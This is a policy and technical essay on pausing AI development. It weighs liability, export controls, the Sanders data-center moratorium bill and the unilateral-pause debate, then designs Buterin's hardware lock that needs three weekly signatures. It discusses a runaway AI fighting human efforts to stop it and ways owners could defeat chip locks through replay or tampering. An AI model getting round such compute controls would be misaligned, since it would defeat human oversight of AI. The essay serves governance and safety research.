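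Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Suppose a company worth $50 billion releases a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the company's own expected loss is only $50 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than a twentieth of what the risk would justify. Lawmakers could narrow the gap by requiring insurance, or by letting courts award extra damages for small accidents that could easily have become disasters.

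Liability also does not solve the problem of military AI, as Buterin acknowledges. People can sue the US government only where Congress has allowed it, and Congress has excluded claims that arise from combat in wartime. Foreign governments also have broad immunity in American courts. A secret weapons program might also do damage before any outsider knew it existed.

### Export controls and a decisive lead

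Governments already restrict AI hardware, mostly by controlling exports. Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the rules several times. Proposals to make exported chips report their location follow the same approach. Buterin objects to the attitude behind it, which he describes as "we trust our side, but not the other side".

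Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for going further. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that the United States and its allies should build superintelligence well before China does. A lead of a year or two would give them time to make it safe, but a month or two would not. Once they were clearly going to win, they could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise to stay out of its affairs if it accepted limits on AI. Buterin describes the plan more bluntly, saying the United States would first race so far ahead that nobody could challenge it, then pressure China into a treaty that capped its AI hardware.

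Buterin fears that this plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control. Chinese leaders who expect to receive terms later have a strong reason to hurry now, and perhaps to steal or sabotage American work. If the plan succeeds anyway, one government will hold more power than any before it. Fast progress makes the race more dangerous. In the worst case he described to 80,000 Hours, a single breakthrough, such as one that multiplies available compute by 100, would let its discoverer find all the remaining improvements before anyone else. A rival who expected this would want to act before the breakthrough.

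If limits are necessary, Buterin wants to put everyone "on an equal footing" and do the hard work of getting governments to cooperate. Aschenbrenner's plan is appealing because it does not depend on that cooperation, at least at first. The US government can restrict exports on its own, but it cannot make China negotiate, and it has to do something in the meantime. Equal rules would also preserve any existing lead. If one country has five times as many AI chips as another and both switch off 90% of them, the first still has five times as many. The country that is behind may refuse to sign for that reason, and the country that is ahead may prefer not to pause.

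So far, there is only limited evidence that export controls can secure a lasting lead. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US rules, and still came close to the frontier. Controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. That would make Buterin's proposal harder to carry out, because its off switch depends on a few chipmakers, and the new ones would be in a country that has learned not to rely on foreign suppliers.

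### Stopping data center construction

In the United States, political pressure to slow AI has focused on data centers. In early December 2025, more than 200 groups, including religious organizations and doctors, called for a national moratorium on new ones, according to McKibben in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont soon joined them. He said that data centers were powering an unregulated sprint to develop AI and that billionaires would gain at the expense of ordinary people, Basu reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*.

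Buterin replied on X in mid-December. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025), he thought a "pause button" ready for a critical moment would be more effective than just slowing down immediately. He also wanted policy to distinguish very large chip clusters from consumer hardware.

In an emergency, a pause button can reduce AI computing power much further than a moratorium on construction, and it burdens developers little until someone presses it. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year. A complete halt to construction would hold it at today's level, which after two years would be a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. But every existing chip would still be running, and researchers would still be finding ways to do more with each one. If construction instead continued for those two years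 and someone then cut computing power by 90%, that would leave 40% of today's level.

A hardware pause also has to be in place before the emergency, whereas a government can stop construction with permits and inspectors. Every chip that a company installs without a lock weakens a later pause, so a moratorium that lasted until locked chips were available would help Buterin's plan. He seems to have moved some way toward this view. The newsletter *Crypto Bubble Check* reported in November 2026 that he backed slowing the data center race.

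Sanders turned his call into legislation with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced on March 25, would require companies to stop building and upgrading AI data centers nationwide. The bill covers any site that developers use to build or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts if they use liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Twenty megawatts is enough for about 1,000 such racks, so the size limit would spare home computers and most small server rooms.

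The moratorium has no end date and would last until Congress expressly ended it. Congress would first have to pass laws under which the federal government reviews AI products before release and workers share in the economic gains. These laws would also have to bar subsidies for new data centers, let nearby communities reject them, and ensure that they create union jobs without raising electricity bills or harming the environment.

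Only the review of AI products deals directly with the danger that worries Buterin. The other conditions may be good policy, but a dispute over wages or electricity prices could keep the moratorium going long after a sound safety system was in place. Such a bill may still need this mix of conditions to pass, because higher electricity prices concern many voters who have never thought about superintelligence.

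To address foreign competition, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the ban as a way to stop a global race. The ban is closer to Buterin's idea of equal footing than ordinary export controls are, because Americans would face the same restrictions. However, Congress alone would set the conditions, which include labor standards that few other countries have reason to copy. A country with its own chip industry could keep building data centers without meeting them.

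The text does not exempt the military, though Buterin expects safety laws to do so. Congress could still add an exemption at any time, and that possibility is his main argument against legal shutdowns in general. If officials have to order each facility to close, they can spare the ones they favor. He prefers a technical mechanism that cannot distinguish between locked chips.

The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Local action has gone further. In March, Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with moratoriums and 12 states with proposals for statewide ones. A local ban can protect a town's water and electricity supply, but it does little to slow AI if the developer builds in the next county.

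### Leaving the pause to the AI companies

Some heads of AI companies say they would like to slow down if others did. Sanders's office cited two of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. That condition leaves open what a worried company should do while its competitors keep going.

In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander rejects a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). According to his definition, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), supporters of SURA believe that an AI company worried about safety must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. They also believe that the company's worried employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and that a worried country should restrict AI alone, whatever China does.

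Alexander wants a pause. In his answer to Buterin, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), his first choice is a mutual pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. Plan C, his fallback if the world does not agree to stop, is for those companies to build a lead and then use it to work on safety. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, so people should work for it while preparing the fallback. The fallback gets worse if the most careful companies and employees have already left.

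Decker supports him with an economic argument. Safety takes money and time, for example when a company delays a model to monitor it more closely. A company can spend that money and time only if it is ahead of its competitors and has some market power. If the leaders stopped now, less careful companies would catch up, and everyone would take greater risks. Decker's article carries an advertisement for Mechanize, an AI company, though he says his views are independent of his sponsor.

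Buterin answered on November 28 with an idea from Alexander's earlier writing. Alexander had called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", meaning one that works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for people who are wrong. Buterin regards Plan C as the opposite of what Alexander used to defend, since any company can claim to be the responsible one. He also suspects that most conflicts are between people who all have good reason to think they are right. If so, someone who shows no mercy because they believe they are on the good side may do as much harm as someone who is merely selfish.

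Buterin also had practical doubts about Plan C. According to EconoTimes, he argued that it assumes developers can align a powerful system with human values and separate its capabilities from its safety, and that the leader can keep control under intense pressure. If several companies followed the same plan, each might see the others' faster progress or looser safeguards as a threat and become more secretive. Buterin also doubted that the winner would share the benefits with the whole world. EconoTimes reported his point that national plans for sharing AI wealth may give people in other countries no enforceable claim to it.

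Alexander accepted that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he denied that the better side should then surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He votes for Democrats as the lesser evil and stays on Twitter, which he hates, because worse people would otherwise dominate it.

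Ben Pace argued on the forum LessWrong that these comparisons were misleading, and offered alternatives. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens' group or arrest it too. In another alternative, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction, and a country races to stockpile them so that it can threaten extinction before its rival does.

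The two sets of comparisons fit different dangers. Alexander's comparisons work well if the main danger is that the wrong people will control AI, because a careful company that stops hands power to a careless one. Pace's comparisons work better if the AI itself is the danger, since it could kill everyone regardless of who built it. Most people in this debate fear both to some degree, so they have to weigh one risk against the other.

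Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company's superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless company's has a 60% chance. If the careful company stops, the careless one wins, and the risk is 60%. If both race and each is equally likely to win, the risk is 40%, so Alexander is right that staying in helps. But competition may make both companies cut corners. If that adds more than 20 percentage points to each company's risk, the careful company would do better to stop. Stopping would also be better if it made a worldwide pause likely enough. If the risk under such a pause were 10%, a 40% chance of a pause would make the overall risk 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 60% = 40%, the same as if both companies raced without cutting corners.

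Nobody knows the real values, and the people estimating them often work for the companies concerned. Buterin's moral argument is most useful here, because every company in the race is inclined to assign itself the 20%. But his argument does not show that stopping alone would be safer, since a careful company could refuse to race for admirable reasons and still leave the world with the 60%.

Companies also have options other than racing or giving up. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argued that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped research on making AI more capable. It defines the pause itself, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and moves its staff to safety work and to products based on existing models. It invites other companies to join,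 and resumes training if they don't. This makes the comparison with surrender much weaker, because a company that can resume loses only part of its lead.

Irving's version still requires a sacrifice that a company barely ahead of its rivals may be unable to make. Plan C has the same problem. CA23 (2026) argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic would probably have less than a month of lead to use for safety at the critical moment. The six-month gap that Alexander estimated between closed and open models helps little, since Anthropic's closest rivals are other closed companies. Employees have more freedom than their companies do. Buterin's options for people who think the work is too dangerous included quitting and publicly explaining why, leaving quietly, and moving to work that is entirely for social benefit.

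Anthropic soon slowed down on its own, to a small degree. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The same essay set out five things that AI legislation should include, as Mowshowitz noted, so Amodei was not offering these measures as a substitute for regulation.

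A six-week pause at one company probably delays dangerous AI by much less than six weeks, because competitors keep training and the company's own researchers keep running smaller experiments. The pause would achieve more if it persuaded another leading company to stop too, which Irving's version is meant to encourage.

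## How the weekly signature would work

Anthropic can end its delay whenever its managers choose, but the owner of a locked chip under Buterin's proposal could not, because the chip would stop by itself unless permission kept arriving. A lock that let the chip run until someone ordered it to stop would be easy to defeat. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded chips in unknown places with no internet connection.

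Buterin gave only an outline: a trusted chip, three signatures each week that don't name a particular device, and an optional proof that the signatures appeared on a blockchain. He did not say how the signers would create their keys, what exactly they would sign, how a chip would measure a week, or which signature scheme it would use. Standard methods can fill most of these gaps.

### From the keys to the chip

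Each signer first creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key offline, with backups in several places, and gives the public key to the chipmakers, who build all three signers' public keys into every lock. In Petrie's design the keys are part of the circuit, so nobody can change them after the chip leaves the factory. Public keys are not secret, so someone who takes a chip apart and reads them gains nothing.

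Every week, each signer signs a short message such as "locked chips may run in week w", where w counts the weeks from an agreed start date. The signers publish their signatures, and owners download them and pass them to their chips. A chip then applies this rule:

run in week w only if V(A, w, a) and V(B, w, b) and V(C, w, c)

A, B and C are the public keys, and a, b and c are that week's three signatures. V is the check, which returns true if the signature matches the key and the week, and false otherwise.

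As a toy example with RSA, suppose the signers publish the numbers 33, 55 and 51, each with the exponent 3. For week 2 they publish the signatures 29, 18 and 8. The chip cubes each signature, divides by that signer's number and keeps the remainder. All three remainders are 2, which matches the week number, so the chip runs. If the third signer publishes nothing and the owner guesses 9, the third remainder is 15 and the chip stops.

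The weekly message is easy to deliver because it is small. Three typical elliptic-curve signatures take up 192 bytes, which fits in two text messages. One copy serves a whole data center, and staff could carry it by hand to offline machines. Buterin expected the inconvenience of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices. This is a weak barrier because most phones and laptops already go online every day.

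### When one signer withholds

Suppose the scheme starts on Monday, January 1, 2029, each week begins at midnight on Monday, and the signers publish their signatures at noon on the Thursday before. In March, the third signer decides that AI has become too dangerous.

| Date | What the signers do | Locked chips |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, March 1, noon | All three sign for week 10 | Running on the signatures for week 9 |
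| Monday, March 5, midnight | Nothing | Week 10 begins and they keep running |
| Tuesday, March 6, noon | The third signer decides to withhold | Running |
| Thursday, March 8, noon | Only two sign for week 11 | Running |
| Monday, March 12, midnight | Nothing | Week 11 begins and they all stop |
| Thursday, March 7, 2030, noon | All three sign for week 63 | Stopped |
| Monday, March 11, 2030, midnight | Nothing | They start again after 52 weeks |

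The chips run for five and a half days after the signer decides to stop them. They would have run for three and a half days if the signer had decided just before noon on Thursday, and for ten and a half if it had decided just after signing. Signatures can't be withdrawn, so a signer that signed ten weeks ahead for convenience couldn't stop the chips during those weeks.

Buterin wrote that cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether a runaway AI wins or loses "a fast-paced battle" against the people trying to stop it. A ten-day delay is long in such a battle. The signers could instead sign every day at noon for the day that begins at midnight, which would reduce the delay to 12 to 36 hours. However, a network failure or a mistake at one signer's office could then stop the world's AI chips overnight. Petrie recommends permissions that last for days, so people have time to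 restore communications. The weekly version is better suited to warning signs that build up over a month than to an AI that is already attacking.

### Why it permits all chips or none

The rule uses the same keys, week number and signatures for every chip, and it does not include a serial number, owner or country. Three signatures that unlock a chip in Texas therefore also unlock one in Shenzhen. The signers cannot exclude a particular chip, even if they all want to.

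This holds only if every lock contains the same three public keys. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who steals one key can't unlock everything. That is sensible for an ordinary off-switch, but it would undermine Buterin's, because if chips for one country had their own keys, the signers could permit those chips and stop the rest. With a single set of keys, though, a thief who stole all three private keys could unlock every chip in the world. Inspectors would also need to open a sample of chips from each factory to confirm that the keys match.

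### Publishing the permission on a blockchain

The signers could still favor someone by keeping their signatures secret. Suppose all three announce a pause but privately sign for week 11 and send the signatures to one army. The signatures would work on any chip, but nobody else would have them. A single leak would end the pause for everyone, but armies have experience keeping secrets.

Buterin's optional proof deals with this. A chip would run only if it also received a zero-knowledge proof that the week's signatures were on a blockchain. On Ethereum, for example, many independent computers called validators sign each new block of records. A program could check the blocks and the validators' signatures, find the three weekly signatures among the records, and produce a proof that it had done this correctly. The chip would check only the proof.

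The proof is useful because it can be short and quick to check even when it covers a very long calculation, so the lock does not need to store or read a blockchain. The proof does not need to hide any information, since the signatures are public.

With this requirement, signatures that unlock the army's chips must appear in a public record that anyone can copy. Other owners would find them and restart their own chips, probably within minutes. The signers could still end a pause, but not secretly for one user. To get around the proof, the army would have to get enough validators to sign a private version of the blockchain. On Ethereum, validators who hold two-thirds of the currency pledged to the network must approve a block to make it final.

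The drawback is that the chips would stop if the blockchain stopped working or changed its format in a way that old chips couldn't check.

### The problem of old signatures

The signatures for week 10 still match the keys in week 11. If a chip cannot reliably establish the date, its owner can keep giving it the week 10 signatures throughout the pause. Cryptographers call this a replay attack. Publishing the signatures on a blockchain does not prevent it, because an old proof of publication also stays valid.

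Petrie's main design uses a random challenge to prevent the replay of old signatures. The lock generates a new random number, the owner sends it to the authorities, and they sign it. A recorded signature won't work the next time because the number will be different. With 128-bit numbers, the chance that a new one matches any the authorities have already signed is less than one in a trillion trillion.

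But an answer to one chip's number does not work on any other chip. The signers could answer the chips in one data center and ignore those in the next, which Buterin wants to rule out. They would also have far more answers to produce, because Petrie's design has thousands of small locks on each chip, and each lock generates its own number. With 1,000 locks on each of a million chips, every renewal would require a billion answers instead of three signatures.

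A shared signature therefore needs another protection against replay, and a counter could provide it. The chip would permanently record the highest week number it has accepted, reject that number and anything lower, and run for seven days on each signature it accepts. Five years of weekly permissions would take about 260 bits of write-once memory, well below the 2,000 bits Petrie allows for five years of daily ones.

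The counter stops owners from using a signature twice, but not from saving signatures up. Suppose a pause begins after the scheme has run for two years. A chip that has been in a warehouse the whole time would have 104 unused signatures available on the internet, enough to run through a two-year pause. Even a chip in regular use, switched on 80% of the time, would have about 20 weeks of signatures left.

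A clock solves this, because the signature for week 10 expires at the end of week 10 whether or not the chip has used it. An ordinary quartz clock is accurate enough for a weekly permission, since it drifts by only about ten minutes a year, but the chip's owner has a strong incentive to slow the clock down, set it back or cut its power. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss ways for chips to prove their location and suggest that protection against replay may require a secure clock near the chip. They also warn that electronic safeguards may lapse when the power is off, for example during shipping.

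The clock and the counter work better together. If an owner freezes the clock in week 10, the counter still rejects a second use of that week's signatures, so the owner gains at most seven days of running time. An owner could still save up weeks by slowing the clock long before a pause, but would lose a similar amount of computing time beforehand. The random inspections that Buterin suggests could also catch a clock that was months behind.

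The blockchain could also supply the date, although Buterin did not propose this. The chip would generate a random number, and the owner would post it on the blockchain for a small fee. The owner would then give the chip a proof that a block dated in week 11 contains the number and that the signatures for week 11 are on the same blockchain. The block can't be older than the number, so an old proof would fail. The signers would never see the number, so they couldn't use it to choose among chips. A data center could post one short record combining the numbers from all its chips. The lock would still have to limit how long the chip ran on each proof, but it would no longer need a clock that kept the right date for years.

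### Licenses that measure work

Offline licensing is an older idea that handles these problems differently. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version in which a regulator signs a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's ID, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's calculations. The chip checks that the ID is its own and that the license number is higher than any it has used, then counts down the cycles and halts at zero.

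Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running nonstop at 1.65 billion cycles a second would use them up in about a week, but a chip that was busy only a tenth of the time would take ten weeks. Licenses would therefore take longer than dated signatures to enforce a pause, because owners whose chips have been idle can keep using them after the regulator stops issuing new licenses. Owners can also store unused licenses. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more. In his minimal design, switching a chip off also cancels whatever is left of its current license.

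Measuring work allows finer control than measuring time. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a license could count arithmetic operations, energy or data moved to memory instead of hours. For example, a regulator could license a company's chips for 10²⁴ operations in total, so a training run that needed 6 × 10²⁴ would stop after one-sixth of the work. Buterin's weekly signature can't do this because it doesn't limit how much work a chip does in a permitted week, or what the work is for.

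The two designs suit different purposes. A regulator that wants to disable smuggled chips needs licenses tied to particular devices and a record of each device's owner. The weekly signature can't disable smuggled chips, because it gives them the same permission as any others, but it also doesn't require owners to register their chips or tell anyone what they are for.

### If the signature scheme weakens

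A chip sold in 2029 might still be checking signatures in 2034, with keys and a checking circuit that nobody can update. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years, which leaves less time for the signature scheme to weaken. But a shortage of permitted computing power would give owners a reason to use old chips for longer.

Someone who could work out the private keys from the public ones could sign for any week. The same signatures unlock every chip, which prevents favoritism but would make a forgery more damaging, since one forged set would unlock every locked chip in the world. The blockchain requirement would make the forgery public, but it would not help if the same weakness affected the blockchain, and Ethereum's validators also use elliptic-curve signatures.

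This risk became more concrete on December 2, 2026, when the NSA, the US agency responsible for codebreaking and protecting classified systems, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The discoveries were one reason for the government's push toward post-quantum schemes. Eight companies joined that push the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

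The public does not know which schemes are affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) noted that even NIST, which sets US civilian cryptography standards, had named no algorithms in its December 3 statement. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve systems were affected, according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Petrie's main design uses an elliptic-curve scheme.

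The discoveries do not mean that anyone can forge such signatures today. The joint US government statement said they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). OpenAI and Anthropic gave a similar assurance a few days later, while still recommending a faster move (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). But a lock with fixed keys cannot replace a weak scheme through a software update, as a bank usually can. The NSA specifically warned that signature-checking hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that a bad choice could force owners to replace it.

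Switching to a post-quantum scheme would leave some doubt, because one of the main candidates has also lost some support. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, a US standard for post-quantum signatures, and ML-KEM, a related standard for encryption. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) judged the attack far from practical. Against the current standards, it would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already out of reach. The group still expected improvements to the attack soon. A lock with fixed keys depends on the mathematics staying secure over the long run, and Otto quoted Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in its long-run security.

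The group recommended combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Buterin's 3-of-3 rule makes this easy, because each signer could use a different scheme and a forger would have to break all three to unlock the chips alone. However, a signer whose scheme was broken would lose its veto, since anyone could then sign in its name. Requiring two schemes from every signer would be safer, but each chip would then have to check six signatures a week instead of three.

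One of the two could rely only on a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length and which nobody knows how to reverse. A signer could pick a secret number, apply the function 1,040 times, and have the chipmakers build the final result into every lock. The signer would reveal the result of step 1,039 in week 1, the result of step 1,038 in week 2, and so on for 20 years. In week 10, a chip would apply the function ten times to the number it received and check that the outcome matched the built-in result. Anyone with the number for week 10 could calculate the numbers for earlier weeks, which have expired, but not the number for week 11.

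This method does not depend on RSA, elliptic curves or the mathematics that Anthropic attacked. It can announce only the next week, which is all the lock needs. Standard hash-based signatures can sign any message, but their main disadvantage is size. One version takes nearly 8,000 bytes, which would burden a busy website but is trivial once a week. Petrie's other fallback, a secret key stored in each lock, fits Buterin's plan less well. An attacker who extracted a secret shared by all chips could unlock them all, while giving each chip its own secret would let the signers favor some chips over others.

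Extra schemes also add keys that signers could lose. If a signer permanently lost a key that the chips required, nobody could produce its signature again, and every locked chip would stop for good. Backups reduce this risk. The chips could also accept replacement keys, which fits the advice of the NSA and the review group to build systems with changeable cryptography. But an attacker who gained control of the replacement process would control the lock, and Petrie fixes the keys in the circuit partly to prevent tampering. A compromise would be to build in a second set of hash-based keys, keep their private halves offline, and use them only to approve replacements that all three signers support.

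## Building the lock into AI chips

No company sells an AI chip that needs permission from three outside bodies to keep running, but several parts of such a lock are already in commercial products. Intel has sold processors with features that stay off until the customer buys a digital license. In 2021 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made some of its graphics cards slow down when they mined cryptocurrency, so that more of them would go to gamers. The built-in software on its H100, an AI chip for data centers, runs only if Nvidia has signed it, and outsiders can verify which version the chip is running.

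*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware by how close they are to use. Inspectors could visit data centers now, but off-switches inside chips still need research because nobody has a working prototype. Systems in which several parties must approve a large training run before it starts get the lowest rating, "speculative". These are the closest match to Buterin's 3-of-3 rule, but the difficulty is mostly organizational. Checking three signatures instead of one is routine, and cryptocurrency wallets have done it for more than a decade. Ansari asks who the parties should be, how they would manage their keys, and what should happen if one of them doesn't respond. Under Buterin's proposal, the chips would stop in that case.

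### A lock in the firmware

The quickest way to add a lock would be to change a chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs it, without changing its circuits. Petrie's 2024 design for offline licensing, in which a chip halts once its license is used up, does this and needs three fairly common security features.

The chip must reject firmware that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature, or its owner could install a version without the lock. It must also reject versions from before the lock was added, because the manufacturer signed those too. It does this by permanently recording the lowest version number it will accept. If the lock arrives in version 20, the chip raises its minimum to 20, and version 19 no longer works. The chip also needs memory that survives a power cut and that the owner can't rewrite, to record which licenses it has used.

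Nvidia's public description of the H100 implies that it has all three. Petrie estimated that engineers could produce a first working version in about three months and a sturdier one in six, and that existing chips could support licensing within a year. The lock looked easier to build than Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, because it doesn't have to recognize what the chip is working on. These are rough guesses made without access to Nvidia's designs, and no one has built the firmware yet.

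The mining limit also shows how such a lock can fail. Within weeks of selling the first limited cards, Nvidia accidentally released test software that removed the limit. Petrie warns that if a manufacturer signs even one flawed version of its software, anyone whose chip accepts it can refuse later updates and exploit the flaw indefinitely.

Existing chips may also have too little memory for Buterin's weekly permission. Petrie guesses that these chips have tens or hundreds of unused write-once bits, and suggests issuing larger licenses so that each chip needs fewer of them. At one bit a week, 100 bits would run out in less than two years. With a monthly permission, they would last about eight years, but a pause might then take a month or more to start.

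The manufacturer's control over firmware is a bigger problem for the 3-of-3 rule. In Petrie's design, the firmware contains the public key that the chip uses to check licenses. Requiring several regulators to sign each license would protect against the theft of one regulator's key. But Nvidia could still sign new firmware with different keys or no lock at all, and a government could order it to do this for its own army's chips. To prevent that, the chip would also have to require all three signers' approval for new firmware. Chips already in use probably can't do this, because their startup check relies on the manufacturer's signature alone.

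The other limit is physical attack. Petrie accepts that an owner with physical access to the chip might defeat a firmware lock, but expects this to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

In 2025, Petrie proposed an embedded off-switch that makes physical attacks harder by spreading the lock across the whole chip. The switch consists of thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, that work independently.

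Each block keeps a count of the operations it may still perform. The count starts at zero whenever the power comes on, rises only when the authorities sign the block's latest random number, and falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its small but essential share of the chip's work, which might be adding numbers or sending data left or right depending on the first digit of the data's address. A chip with even a few disabled blocks would produce faulty results.

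An attacker would therefore have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has to disable 1,000 blocks and succeeds with each one 99% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of ending up with a working chip is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. A design flaw shared by all the blocks could let an attacker defeat them together, so Petrie suggests putting several different kinds of block on each chip.

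The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari considers 40,000 tight because it leaves little room for the defenses that makers of bank cards add to their chips. But even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5% of the H100's transistors.

Timekeeping is harder to solve. Buterin's shared signatures need a clock and a counter in place of random numbers, and a single clock for all the blocks would again give attackers one target. A separate counter in each block would help but would need more memory. Nobody has worked out this combination in detail. Petrie's design uses standard circuit components, and engineers have built compact versions of some of them, including the signature check, but they have not built a chip that contains the whole system.

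### A sealed case with a second processor

A third approach would place the safeguard outside the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, describes a system called FlexHEG. An AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed case with a "guarantee processor", and all data going in or out would pass through that processor. It could count the chip's operations, prove facts about a training run without revealing the model, or block work that broke an agreed rule. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

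FlexHEG comes closer to Buterin's idea of shared control than most hardware proposals. The chips could require a license signed by all or a majority of a chosen group of governments. The same governments could approve software updates, which would let them replace a weakened signature scheme without replacing the chips.

It could also make a pause more selective. Petrie and colleagues suggest a basic set of permitted uses that would continue after a license expired, such as work on small clusters or on models the authorities had already approved. A hospital could then keep using an approved diagnostic model while new training stopped. But unlike the all-or-nothing signature, this would require someone to decide which models to approve, and they could favor models from their own country.

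Slowing chips down might provide some of the same benefit without a list of approved models. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from the research organization RAND in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping. If every locked chip slowed this much during a pause, their combined computing power would fall by 99%, the upper end of Buterin's range, and owners could use the remaining 1% as they chose.

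Only parts of FlexHEG exist. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside and two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are developing trustworthy records of how a model was trained. None of this work can stop a chip from running. Engineers could build the full system into the chip itself, which would be the most secure option, or attach it to existing equipment, which would be faster but easier to undo. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading chip designs, not counting the time for older chips to fall out of use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes its own "pause button", calls FlexHEGs conceptual and recommends pursuing simpler offline licensing in parallel.

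### How much tampering a lock must withstand

The survey by O'Gara and colleagues grew out of a 2024 workshop and contains more open questions than test results. They distinguish several levels of protection. Tamper-proof hardware would stop every relevant attacker, while tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some of them. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector quickly find signs of an attack but doesn't prevent it.

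Much of the existing research on tampering concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so a sealed case must release heat while keeping tools out. Sealing the case also makes repairs harder. False alarms would be expensive if the case responded by destroying the chip. If each chip had one false alarm a century on average, a data center with 100,000 chips would have nearly three a day.

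The protection a lock needs depends on who wants to break it. A company that fears fines may give up if breaking the lock costs more than complying. A government that wants to cheat while appearing to comply has to worry about leaving evidence, such as marks on the hardware's case. Such evidence won't deter a government that openly leaves the agreement, so only a lock it can't break would hold it back.

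Ansari thinks that national laboratories could break into individual chips but could not economically do so for thousands. The greater danger is that a government secretly changes the design or a factory's production process, because every chip from that factory would then have the same weakness. Ansari applies the standard used by nuclear inspectors, which requires that cheating leave evidence but not that it be impossible. This works well for a pause that governments want to keep, but it offers much less protection against a government that wants to leave, particularly one with chip factories, which could start making chips without locks.

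### What inspectors would check

Inspection would start at the factory, where inspectors would take chips at random, cut some open, and compare the circuits with the agreed design. For the embedded off-switch, they would have to confirm that every route through the chip includes several security blocks, so that no work can bypass the lock. They would also need to look for hidden functions that someone could use to spy on owners or shut down selected chips.

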